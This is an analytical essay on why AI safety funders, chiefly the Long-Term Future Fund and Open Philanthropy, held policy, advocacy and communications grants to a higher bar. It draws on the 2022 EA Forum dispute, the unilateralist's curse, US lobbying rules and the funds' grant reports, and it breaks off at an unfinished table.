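# Why AI safety funders set a higher bar for policy, communications and advocacy grants

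## The funders, the kinds of work and the complaint of 2022

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Philanthropists pay for much of it, and their grantmakers set a bar, which is the expected benefit per dollar or the quality of applicant they require before making a grant. Two of the main funders, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Open Philanthropy, have set a higher bar for people who want to lobby officials, campaign or speak to the public than for people who want to do research. Much of their reasoning concerns downside risk, the chance that a funded project leaves things worse than if it had never existed. Critics think this caution has done the field more harm than it prevented.

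### Two overlapping funders

The LTFF made many small grants, often to individuals, from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in 2026. It was part of EA Funds, which serves donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money. A handful of managers chose the grants. In 2020 there were five, all volunteers (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020), including Asya Bergal, who became chair the next year. From March 2022 to March 2023, by its own count, the fund approved 263 of 878 applications, granting $34,600 on average and about $9.1 million in total. About 40% of its money had historically come from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from other donors, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whose gift of $675,000 is listed in the grant report *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021).

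At the LTFF, one manager took charge of each application and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their scores, and the fund paid if the average cleared a threshold, which had long been between 2.0 and 2.5 and rose to 2.9 in 2023 when donations fell. The fund described only one threshold for all applicants, which suggests that a higher bar for policy work came from the scores themselves, as managers marked a project down for what might go wrong.

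Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic grantmaker in AI safety. Its staff investigate projects and recommend grants to donors. For most of its history those donors were one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so their preferences mattered. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director describes the earlier organisation as primarily "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", the couple's foundation, which has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*). When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the couple had given away over $4 billion with its help, on causes from malaria to farm animals, and that other donors had supplied a little over $100 million in 2024.

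Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants vary enormously in size. One man already had Open Philanthropy money to study AI on his own when the LTFF supported him in 2021. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active sign-off from just one person besides its main investigator. For goals that are hard to measure, such as a lower chance of catastrophe, the funder relies more on qualitative comparison and ranking than on formal cost-effectiveness estimates, so outsiders can't check its bar against a published figure.

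The two funders had close ties, so their opinions should not be counted as independent. *EA Funds organisational update*, written by Caleb Parikh of EA Funds in 2023, describes the overlap. Bergal joined the LTFF in June 2020, became its chair in February 2021 and started work at Open Philanthropy that April while still chairing the fund. Her supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Parikh. Open Philanthropy had paid the whole operating budget of EA Funds over the year before the update. Bergal did try to keep her roles separate. In the July 2021 grant report, she wrote that her views were not her employer's and that a rejection by the LTFF did not lower anyone's chances at Open Philanthropy. That may well have been true of the formal decisions, but she still brought the same judgment to both jobs. In 2023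 the two organisations announced that the chair would step down, partly so that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

### Four kinds of work

Suppose four people each ask for $40,000. They are invented, but the differences between them run through the whole dispute.

A law graduate wants to spend six months working out who should pay when an AI system causes damage. This is policy research, because she will publish a paper but not press anyone to act on it. A former Senate aide wants to spend six months meeting congressional staff to explain what current AI systems can do. This is policymaker-facing work, because it involves direct contact with officials. An organiser wants to do advocacy, using petitions, rallies and calls to legislators to get a particular licensing bill passed. A video-maker wants to do communications work, explaining AI risk to a general audience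 on YouTube.

Real projects mix these kinds of work. The aide is also doing advocacy if he ends his briefing by asking for a vote, and a committee may invite the law graduate to testify. A funder who sets a higher bar for "policy" could mean any of the first three kinds.

### What US law permits

A project's legal form decides some of this before any funder judges it. Most US charities have 501(c)(3) status, named after a section of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the law limits how much the charity may lobby. By default, lobbying must form "no substantial part" of its activities. The tax authority, the IRS, has never fixed a percentage, but Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018) puts the usual professional advice at 3–5% of everything the organisation does, including volunteers' time.

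A charity can choose to follow dollar limits instead. Under the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, it may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable work and a shrinking share of anything above that, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. If it exceeds the limit in one year, it pays a 25% tax on the excess, and if it lobbies excessively over four years, it can lose its tax exemption. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* sets out an absolute ban on supporting or opposing candidates in elections.

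Private foundations cannot use the dollar limits. Under *26 CFR 1.501(h)-1*, a foundation owes tax on any lobbying expenditure. By contrast, a 501(c)(4) organisation may make lobbying its primary activity, according to the IRS, and may do some campaigning as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. Donors to a 501(c)(4) cannot deduct their gifts.

Of the four applicants, the organiser would therefore fit best in a 501(c)(4), while a charity could support the law graduate or the video-maker without running into the limits on lobbying. Whether those limits cover the aide's work depends on what he says, since they apply to attempts to influence legislation. The law can explain why a charitable fund hesitates over lobbying and campaigns, but it explains much less of the hesitation over briefings or videos.

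Paying individuals also requires more checking. A charity has to show that its money serves charitable purposes, and when it pays a person rather than another charity, it has to do the checking itself because the recipient isn't already under the same duty. A commenter in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session made roughly this point, with the caveat that he might have the rules wrong. The fund's managers also could not make grants on their own authority. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes their choices as recommendations to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the host charity, which then tested each one against its charitable objectives.

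This friction affected what the fund considered. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* lists grants to individuals and work "adjacent to policy and non-partisan advocacy" among the legally complex kinds, many of which took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for CEA. Its author admits that, over time, he shaped what he was willing to consider around the host's constraints. He was writing in 2026, however, and does not say how much this mattered in 2022. The same friction would also have counted against grants to individual researchers, which the fund often made.

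### The unilateralist's curse

Much of the worry about downside risk rests on an argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The argument concerns a group of people who all want to serve the common good, any one of whom can take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value with some error. The person who most overestimates it is the most likely to act, so harmful actions happen too often even if nobody is selfish and the group's average estimate is right. One example in the paper is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, something many others could have done but hadn't.

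In the model, a project has true value *V*, and each of *N* funders sees *V* plus an independent random error. A funder funds the project if this estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one funder wrongly approves a harmful project with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of the *N* does so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose a project is worth −1, and funders' estimates of its value have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. A funder approves the project only if her error is larger than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five funders, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.84^5, or about 42%. The project therefore gets funded about 58% of the time, compared with 16% if there were only one funder.

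The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is unlikely to hold for funders who share staff, advisers and reading. The table shows the same example for different degrees of overlap, along with the opposite case, a good project worth +1.

| Errors of the five funders | At least one funds a project worth −1 | All five refuse a project worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 0.01% |
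| Correlation of 0.5 between any two | 41% | 1.5% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% |

As the funders' errors converge, the curse weakens, because five funders who make the same mistakes amount to one funder. But good projects also lose some protection, because an applicant whom one funder underrates can no longer count on another to judge the project differently. Given how far the LTFF and Open Philanthropy overlapped, the lower rows probably describe those two better than the top row does.

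Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies, such as pooling information or holding a vote. Another is a formal version of the higher bar, in which each agent acts only if its estimate clears some threshold above zero. In their worked case, where projects are as likely to be harmful as helpful, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations of the error for two agents and 1 for four. The argument applies to any kind of project, so it supports a higher bar for advocacy than for research only if advocacy projects are more often harmful, or more badly so, or if funders judge them less accurately.

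The opposite problem arises when any one of several people can block a project. The most pessimistic of them then decides, and good projects are blocked too often. If five advisers each have a veto over a project worth +1, with the same independent errors, they block it 58% of the time. Two advisers block it 29% of the time. A funder who guards against the curse by giving several people a veto can therefore reject too many good projects.

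Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers with access would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, which is plausible but hard to test. The later essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession.

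### Hilton's complaint

In August 2022 Sam Hilton, who had received an LTFF grant in 2019 for work to influence policy, made the complaint public on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022) opens by arguing that although the fund said it wanted to support "policy analysis, advocacy" and invited applications in online policy groups, it almost never funded such projects, as far as he could tell, least of all new ones. Hilton found only one grant for influencing policy in the fund's public reports, his own, and the fund told him of at least one more that it had not written up.

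He knew of five rejected applications without looking for them. One came from a person at an established think tank, three from groups that wanted to start something like a think tank, and one from a group planning a mass campaign. All had seemed competent to him, and one had since received funding from FTX.

Five rejections are weak evidence on their own. The LTFF rejected about 70% of all applicants in the year to March 2023, and at that rate five ordinary applicants would all be rejected about one time in six. Hilton also had no way of knowing how many policy applicants had succeeded without publicity.

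The feedback that Hilton passed on is more telling. Some applicants told him the managers saw high downside risks but could not say what they were, or wanted to fund the project but an anonymous person had vetoed it. Others heard that new policy projects were too risky, or that a project might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the fund changed its mind. Hilton pointed out that if different people veto different things, the effective bar can rise well above that of any single person. The replies are his paraphrases of what applicants told him, and he published no letters. He also complained that his own interviewer had spent an hour asking why anyone should do policy work at all, but he softened this charge after learning that the same manager questioned AI safety researchers in a similar way.

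Hilton called his evidence "all circumstantial" and acknowledged that the rejected projects might really have been harmful. His post is one applicant's account, and he had a stake in policy work. His strongest evidence was that LTFF staff had told him they applied a higher bar to policy work than to other grants. He asked the fund to say so on its website, so that applicants would not waste their time and other donors would not assume that the LTFF was meeting the need for policy funding. In a comment under the post, Bergal confirmed that the bar was higher for projects that involve contact with policymakers.

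## The Long-Term Future Fund's reasons and the replies to them

Bergal replied to Hilton within hours in the thread under *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*. She wrote that her bar was "much higher" for policymaker-facing work than for policy research, in what is probably the clearest public statement of the LTFF's policy. The fund regularly paid for research, including work at the Centre for Governance of AI and by PhD students. She could think of three grants in the previous year for work with policymakers, two of them to new projects.

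She endorsed the policy but spoke only for herself, because the fund acted more like a collection of managers than a single body. She suspected that many of the others also had a high bar, and that her own opinion had strongly influenced past decisions. As chair, she also chose the lead manager for each application. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that he broadly agreed with her, though by then she also worked there. Her comment is good evidence of what she believed, but nobody outside the fund can check it against the applications she turned down.

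### Four ways to do harm

Bergal named four things that could go wrong when a project deals with policymakers. The next day Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several EA funders over policy projects, replied to each. He thought these funders overrated the risk of accidental harm, especially from new projects, but he limited the claim to Western democracies and said he knew the LTFF less well than some others did. Bergal replied on 15 August.

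A project might push a harmful policy. Moss thought it hard to do much damage this way, because lobbyists, agency staff, think tanks and the press all try to change any proposal, and little becomes law until quite different groups accept it. This process weakens good proposals but also stops bad ones. Bergal agreed that this harm was very unlikely for most grants, but thought it more likely for projects unusually good at getting things implemented. Moss's argument also weakens his own case, because if most proposals fail, a policy project is less likely to do either good or harm. And the process mainly tests whether organised interests will accept a proposal, which is a poor test of whether it makes AI safer.

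Bergal also worried that policy projects could make key issues partisan, so that one party opposes measures it might otherwise have accepted. Moss replied that electoral campaigns were much more likely to cause this than ordinary policy work, and that a campaign had just tested the idea. In May 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had strong support among effective altruists, ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (Stites and Brynelson, 2022) reports more than $12 million in outside spending on his behalf, most of it tied to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Flynn finished second of nine candidates. Moss considered the campaign one of the riskiest things the movement had ever done, but he saw almost no sign that it had politicised concern for the long-term future.

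Flynn's campaign was a weak test because Moss was writing only three months after the vote and, as he pointed out, Republicans never had to run against Flynn, who lost the primary. The campaign also had little to do with AI. Michigan Public (2022) quotes Flynn's spokesman saying it was about pandemic preparedness, and Daniel Eth (2022), in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, hoped mainly that a Flynn win would bring progress on preventing pandemics. Bergal didn't dispute the example, since she already thought most grants were very unlikely to lead to partisanship.

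By 2025 some people around President Trump treated AI safety as a partisan cause. In October Fortune (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, saw the EA and AI safety lobby as a traditional ally of the left. A month later, according to Fortune (2025), Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that public distrust of AI was not organic. He pointed to research that found much of the money behind groups favouring strict regulation came from a few EA donors, including Bankman-Fried. This partly supports Bergal's worry. But both men were defending a policy of faster AI development, and Sacks's charge is largely about who the donors are, so a higher bar for lobbying might not have prevented it.

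Voters seem less divided. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 US adults surveyed in September thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. On handling AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A YouGov poll (2026) a few months earlier found a much smaller gap, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly.

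That doesn't settle the matter either, because voters who agree about the pace of AI may still disagree about a particular bill. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans care more about competing with China and Democrats more about the environment, and that Trump resists a slowdown because he fears China would gain from it. A poll also can't show whether funders' restraint helped to keep the issue bipartisan or made no difference.

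Bergal also worried that clumsy advocates would leave policymakers thinking that people who care about the long-term future are unrealistic, incompetent or unpleasant to work with. Moss thought this problem largely corrected itself, since such advocates would get nowhere and would waste only the funder's money. Bergal disagreed because, in her experience, people who want to talk to policymakers often do get someone's attention, and that person forms an impression whether or not the policy advances.

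She has the stronger argument. A congressional aide who sits through one bad meeting can refuse the next, even if the first changed no law. Moss had also argued that the reputation of longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority) was safer because it had credible allies, including several billionaires. FTX collapsed that November, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's donors. This embarrassed the movement far more than any junior lobbyist was likely to, but because a donor caused it, it isn't evidence about whether the LTFF judged its applicants well.

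Finally, a project could end up "taking up the space", meaning that anyone who later wanted to approach policymakers about the long-term future would have to work through it. Moss answered that policymakers deal with huge numbers of people, through many offices, so one more group would hardly crowd out others. He also didn't think the problem was specific to policy. Bergal accepted that, but said she had seen it in other EA projects. She thought the obstacle was social, because other people with similar aims assume that someone is already doing the work or feel awkward about competing. That October, a reader considering a joint organisation in Australia asked her for concrete examples, but the thread contains no answer.

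Crowding out is also a risk with research organisations, so it justifies a higher bar for policy work only if it is worse in policy. Bergal didn't try to show that it is. The risk of making a bad impression on officials is therefore the strongest of her four reasons, because it arises only from contact with them and doesn't depend on the project succeeding.

Moss and Hilton both complained that funders left out relevant considerations when weighing grants. Moss said the EA grantmakers he knew judged risk by general impression and almost never assessed the risk of doing nothing. He asked who would talk to policymakers if nobody from the field did, and whether the funder would like what that person said. Hilton gave the early months of COVID as an example of an opening that a slow funder would miss. He added that a grant can itself lower a project's risk, for example by paying for a good communications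 person. Bergal replied that managers had little time, and that it made sense to spend it on projects with unusually large potential benefits.

### Too little to ask for

Bergal most disputed Moss's assumption that the rejected projects could have done a lot of good. She couldn't remember any that had seemed to have a huge upside. She typically reasoned that a project offered little because its requests to policymakers weren't very good, and that the particular person or plan carried some risk. Many of the rejected applicants had wanted to work on AI policy, and she didn't think the field had good concrete things to ask for yet.

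A project's expected benefit matters as much as the four risks, because it determines how much a small risk should count. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of doing 10 units of harm, which is an expected harm of 0.5. If it would otherwise do 5 units of good, the risk hardly affects the decision. If it would do only 0.4, the expected harm exceeds the good. But a project that offers very little would fail an ordinary bar too. If weak proposals were the main problem, Bergal could have rejected them without a special policy for contact with officials.

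Hilton returned to this point on 2 September. He saw no shortage of proposals and pointed to a database of more than 250. In two years of policy work in Britain, he wrote, he had never run out of low-risk AI policies to advocate, such as caution in military use or incentives for government to hire competent staff who understand risk. He also estimated that the parliamentary group for future generations, the project his LTFF grant had supported, achieved a policy change about every nine months, at a cost of roughly £35,000 each.

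Bergal's complaint was about quality, so the length of the list doesn't address it. The number of policy changes is relevant only if those changes reduce the risk of catastrophe, and Hilton conceded that this effect was probably small. He thought AI policy in Britain had only a minimal chance of reducing existential risk from AI, which British politicians were not yet taking up.

Hilton and Bergal were also talking about different projects. None of the rejected applications Hilton knew of had focused on AI. He guessed that AI was about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as biological and unforeseen risks, but that British policy work could reduce those other risks about six times as easily. On his figures, policy work on the other risks was worth roughly twice as much as policy work on AI. Bergal's remark about a lack of good requests on AI was not a reason to reject projects on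 other risks, and she did not reply to this comment from Hilton in the thread.

Her argument also holds only while there are no good requests to make. Ortutay and Sanders note that by 2026 even the leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. A manager who had rejected AI policy projects in 2022 because they had nothing useful to ask for would have had to reconsider.

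### Habryka's scepticism

Oliver Habryka, the manager who had interviewed Hilton, had broader doubts. He described himself as probably the fund's greatest sceptic of policy work, especially policy analysis inside government and plans to get clever people into official posts. He had seen such efforts fail quite a few times, and many people he interviewed found it hard to think clearly once they worked in government. Trying to get "our guys" into power also struck him as uncooperative and bad for the movement's own thinking.

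Habryka saw little progress in alignment research either. But he thought it more likely that at least some of it would work, and he believed that an additional bad research project did less damage than an additional bad advocacy project. The case for a higher bar for advocacy depends heavily on that comparison, which he stated in the thread without defending. Linchuan Zhang, another manager, objected that most plans for improving the long-term future will fail, whatever the field. Zhang also worried that Habryka was implying a higher bar for policy than the managers, including Habryka, actually used.

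Habryka also said that policy work had produced hardly any successes for the long-term future. When a commenter suggested that few people had funded such work, he and Zhang pointed to Open Philanthropy, whose largest grant at the time had gone to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Habryka knew of at least $20 million more for other policy projects. The commenter then offered removing lead from the air as an example of success. Habryka agreed that this might be a great intervention, but didn't count it because nobody had gone into policy to achieve it for the sake of the long-term future. Although that is a fair way to judge the movement's record, it is odd to exclude the example for that reason when judging whether policy work can succeed at all.

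Habryka's doubts probably explain fewer rejections than Hilton's interview might suggest. Hilton replied that neither he nor the five applicants he knew of had proposed anything like placing people in government, and Habryka apologised for giving that impression. Bergal said that Habryka had led almost none of the policy grant evaluations. She had assigned him to Hilton because she expected Hilton, who knew the community well, to be open to a frank argument.

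### Experience and permanence

Bergal was much more likely to fund senior applicants, other things being equal, and gave a lot of weight to previous policy experience. Hilton had heard that funders wanted people with about 20 years of experience, which Bergal said was too high. Hilton thought the preference for seniority could backfire, because senior people often carry political baggage while junior people attract less notice. Both could be right, since a former minister is less likely to embarrass the field in a meeting but more likely to be seen as partisan by the other party.

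She also confirmed that the fund set a higher bar for organisations than for other projects, because an organisation is likely to survive even if the fund later decides it isn't worth supporting. The rule covered every field, but it would have especially affected policy applicants. The three would-be think tanks among Hilton's examples would have had to meet both this bar and the one for contact with officials.

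A shortage of time also raised the bar for these grants. A former manager, commenting under Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), recalled that new organisations with large budgets took especially long to evaluate, so the fund found it easier to make grants to individuals. Managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week and relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants. An applicant they didn't know could therefore miss out on funding for a sound policy plan, even if no one had identified a risk in it.

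### Champions, advisers and vetoes

Habryka described the fund's general philosophy as backing a project if at least one manager was excited about it. A colleague needed strong reasons to veto a grant that another manager championed. The scoring system fitted this philosophy only if managers with doubts mostly abstained from scoring. If one manager gave a project the maximum of +5 and one colleague gave it −1, the average would be 2.0, the bottom of the range the fund then used as its threshold.

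The managers often sought outside advice on policy. In borderline cases, Bergal relied heavily on people who worked in policy, giving more weight to those whose judgment she trusted. They knew things she didn't, and she thought they had a stake in the decision because a badly run project could damage their own work. But she admitted that they disagreed with one another a surprising amount, so the choice of adviser made a big difference. She also confirmed that the fund had sometimes rejected projects because of private information about an individual, without revealing the information or its source. To the applicant, that would have looked much like the anonymous veto Hilton described.

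Hilton feared that a nervous manager might consult several experts and reject a project if any of them objected. If three experts each independently object to 30% of projects, only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) get past all three. He stressed that he had no idea whether the fund worked this way. Habryka answered that managers rarely asked more than one or two experts, so he would be surprised if the effect were large. But he conceded that in policy and biological risk a negative opinion from the expert probably meant no grant, and that managers seemed to consult more experts on policy than on other subjects.

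The one-champion rule exposed the fund to the unilateralist's curse, since a single overenthusiastic manager could usually get a grant approved. An adviser with a veto guards against that but also blocks some good projects. In a version of the earlier invented example that illustrates this tradeoff, any one of five managers can champion a project, and each adviser, whose errors are as large as the managers', can block it.

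| Advisers with a veto | Chance of funding a project worth −1 | Chance of funding a project worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| One | 9% | 84% |
| Two | 1.5% | 71% |
| Three | 0.2% | 60% |

One adviser prevents most of the mistakes and blocks relatively few good projects. Adding a second is worth it if harmful projects are roughly twice as common as good ones, or do twice as much damage as good ones do good. Adding a third is worth it only if the ratio is about nine. If Habryka remembered correctly, the fund's practice was therefore defensible on this point, at least for projects that could do serious harm. But the model again assumes independent errors, so it overstates how much advisers from the managers' own circles help.

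The unilateralist's curse fits the LTFF's caution well, but no manager named it in the thread, and it is not the fund's stated reason. Bergal came closest when she wrote that one bad policy project can hurt others, but she was describing who bears the damage, while the curse is about why harmful projects get started.

Bergal's judgment came to matter more as the fund grew. By 2023, most applications went to only one manager, and Bergal gave the second opinion, according to her *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Caleb Parikh commented there that quite a few grants that some people considered marginal seemed "pretty negative" to others, particularly the more experienced managers. With so few people looking at each application, the decision could depend a good deal on who they were.

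Commenters on Hilton's post suggested that the fund hire managers who knew policy. One pointed out that all four managers on the fund's website had computer science degrees and none had policy experience. But the page was out of date and omitted Rebecca Kagan, who had already joined and had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns. She left by 2023. Zhang doubted that such people were easy to find or would necessarily be more generous to policy applicants. Another commenter added that someone who understands Congress may not be able to judge a plan aimed at a federal agency or a foreign government.

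Habryka wrote that nearly all policy applicants to the LTFF asked it not to publish an account of their grant, so managers often referred promising applicants to private donors. He took this wish for secrecy as some evidence that policy work was adversarial and as another reason for doubt.

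## What the Long-Term Future Fund's grant reports show

The LTFF published payout reports, which list its grants and often give the managers' reasons. According to EA Funds, the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, and the reports from September 2020 to March 2024 cover over half of them. In none of the reports do managers state a higher bar for policy, communications or advocacy. In the July and December 2021 reports, both from Bergal's time as chair, they gave reasons case by case and expressed caution only in remarks about particular applicants.

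### Cautious remarks

Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, received $60,000 in 2020. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020), Habryka praised him for treating AI alignment as a technical problem and "not needlessly tribalising his content". Miles cared more about interesting future researchers than reaching the largest audience, and he checked his explanations with people in the field. Habryka didn't expect him to "take unilateral action", but thought there was at least a 5% chance that growing the field at the time was bad, because fast growth could spread bad ideas or attract people without the right background.

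Habryka was therefore already thinking about politicisation and unilateral action two years before Hilton's complaint, and he funded a communicator, Miles, who seemed unlikely to cause either. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list another $121,575 that the fund gave Miles in the period to March 2024, although he had recently gone about a year without releasing a new video.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's report *May 2021* (2021), Bergal raised a similar concern about a $71,500 online course on the economics of advanced AI. She warned that work with broad appeal might misrepresent longtermist ideas, but she trusted the economist Anton Korinek to present them carefully. She also gave $70,000 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and was keenest on its plan to test ways of talking to the public about longtermism.

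In the same round, Daniel Eth, a guest manager, backed a $135,000 grant to the Legal Priorities Project, which did academic legal research that it hoped would eventually influence policymakers. Eth doubted that scholarly arguments often cause policies to pass, but thought the idea was worth trying. He liked that the group could explain "weird" ideas without putting people off, and favoured funding new organisations with a plausible case and "no apparent large downside risk".

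Caleb Parikh came closest to stating a general rule in 2023, when he evaluated a $98,000 grant for Jeffrey Ladish to start Palisade Research. Parikh was generally sceptical of people who went into policy work without first holding lower-stakes positions in similar areas. Ladish satisfied him by taking the downsides seriously and planning with more experienced policy people. Palisade intended to build two or three demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities to show policymakers in time for Senator Chuck Schumer's work on an AI bill.

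Managers were more open about higher bars for some kinds of research. Adam Gleave wrote in two reports that he applied "a fairly high bar" to independent research, because he thought most people did better inside an organisation. Zhang and colleagues announced a higher bar for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because other funders had begun to support it. So it was normal for the LTFF to treat some kinds of work more strictly than others, but the reasons differed. Gleave worried about low productivity, the interpretability decision was based on where money was still scarce, and Bergal's bar for policymaker-facing work was largely about harm. The interpretability announcement was the kind of public notice that Hilton had wanted for policy.

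Research could also do harm. The fund paid $40,000 to turn work on steering language models into academic papers, although Linchuan Zhang warned that better steering might make AI more profitable and speed up its development. Zhang wrote that managers often found this tradeoff hard to judge. Habryka may still be right that, on average, an additional bad research project does less damage than an additional bad advocacy project, but this is far from obvious for research that makes AI more useful.

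### Research, training and books

The policy grants of 2021 mostly fit the distinction Bergal later drew between policy research and contact with policymakers. In July, Bergal and colleagues reported a $177,000 grant to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as a nonprofit outside the University of Oxford. The grant covered legal costs, the first two hires and three months of one organiser's salary, and another funder paid an additional $80,000. Bergal thought GovAI had done the most good by training researchers and practitioners. The only risk she mentioned was that it might lose some of the academic prestige that had helped it recruit.

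In the fund's December 2021 grant report, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues list a grant of about $99,551 to Noemi Dreksler for two years of surveys on AI governance and forecasting. Bergal was particularly interested in a survey of economists, and hoped that a specialist could make such surveys easy for others to request.

Fabio Haenel received $1,571 to attend a two-week summer school on science diplomacy in Barcelona, as preparation for a policy career. The head of EA Funds had met and liked him, and because the grant was small, Bergal relied on Haenel's own opinion of the course. Bergal said in 2022 that she gave a lot of weight to policy experience, but this grant was meant to help someone gain it.

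Habryka, who described himself as the fund's greatest sceptic of policy work, approved $70,000 for David Manheim to continue work on biological risk and policy and to start a longtermist organisation in Israel. He said he hadn't examined the grant in great depth because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would gladly have paid Manheim if it could. A trusted institution's good opinion of an applicant could evidently outweigh much of a funder's scepticism.

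Thomas Moynihan received $27,819 for six months' work on a book about why longtermism became popular now and not earlier in history. Bergal thought that books could bring longtermist ideas further into the mainstream and that this one would appeal to educated readers. She didn't mention any way it could do harm, although a published book is harder to take back than something said in a meeting. In 2022 the fund also approved $50,000 for a general-audience book on the threat from advanced AI and $100,000 for a video game explaining a safety problem to the public. It didn't publish its reasons for either grant. These grants give little sign that the fund set an unusually high bar for communications work.

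### Lobbying and campaigns

The Center for Election Science is an advocacy group that campaigns for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like and the one with the most votes wins. The LTFF gave it $50,000 in 2020 and another $50,000 in late 2021, under Bergal. The group had won ballot initiatives in Fargo and St. Louis at an average cost of $10 per voter.

Gleave, who evaluated the second grant, thought most local governments mattered little for the long-term future, but he hoped successful local examples would persuade countries or new international institutions to adopt approval voting. He considered whether the reform itself might have drawbacks, since an extreme candidate who occasionally wins may help to "reset" a government. But he didn't discuss whether the campaign could backfire or mention any of Bergal's four risks.

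The grant doesn't contradict her policy, because her bar applied to contact with officials and a ballot campaign is aimed at voters. The Center also had a track record and was not known as an AI safety group, so a clumsy campaign would have done the field little harm. But Gleave gave neither explanation. He approved an advocacy grant whose route to long-term benefit he described as indirect, which is hard to reconcile with a high bar for advocacy in general.

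One grant did involve officials. In June 2022, two months before Hilton's complaint, the fund agreed to support Solomon Sia, who wanted to persuade the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission to legalize prediction markets. The fund's list of grants describes the grant as $138,000 for lobbying, while Zhang's longer account describes it as $71,000 for consultation and recommendations. Zhang was impressed by Sia's rare knowledge of technology regulation, but a year later was still unsure how happy to be with the grant. Zhang thought that by then a connection to effective altruism had gone from a mild advantage with regulators to a moderate liability.

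Contact with officials could even count in an applicant's favour. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report *November 2020* (2020), Helen Toner, then a fund manager, explained a $24,000 grant to Nick Hollman for a project with an organisation that advises India's Supreme Court. She thought working with practitioners would make the research more useful because they would give feedback. Bergal became chair shortly afterwards. In December 2023, after Bergal had left, the fund gave the Existential Risk Observatory $24,484 for events with experts, politicians and journalists, with the stated aim of influencing policymaking.

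### Missing grants and missing rejections

The published grants are an incomplete record. Habryka recalled that policy applicants nearly always wanted secrecy and that fund managers often sent them to private donors. The fund had been offering such referrals since at least November 2020, when it also made its first anonymous grant. It made public reports optional in July 2021. The table shows the figures the fund gave for grants it withheld or referred after its first anonymous grant.

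| Period | Grants with no public report | Grants referred to other funders |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to spring 2021 | Not given | 2 ($120,000) |
| August to December 2021 | 2 | 2 ($110,000) |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 52 ($1.41 million) | 2 ($501,000) |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 13 ($529,819) | At least 2 |

The 52 unreported grants were about a sixth of the fund's grants in that period. Nobody outside the fund can tell whether most of them went to policy work. If they did, the published list badly understates the fund's support for that work.

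The referrals don't support Habryka's account very well. The fund counted at least eight in more than three years. The two from late 2021 match grants to John Wentworth for AI safety research and to Peter Hartree for independent study, neither of which was for policy. The managers referred both to private donors because it might have been hard to show that such open-ended work was charitable. Either the managers referred policy applicants informally and left them out of these figures, or they referred them less often than Habryka remembered.

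His remark about secrecy has better support. In the period to March 2024, the fund listed 25 grants without the recipient's name. By a rough count of the descriptions, six of those concerned policy, including $20,000 to study and advise on the regulation of frontier AI models, compared with about 11 of the roughly 100 grants with names. The numbers are small, but they suggest that policy applicants were more likely to want privacy.

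Even a complete list of grants could not show how high the bar was, because the LTFF did not publish its rejections. Suppose it had made six policy grants in a year. The invented figures below show three ways that could have happened.

| Explanation | Policy applicants | Share accepted | Policy grants |
|---|---|---|---|
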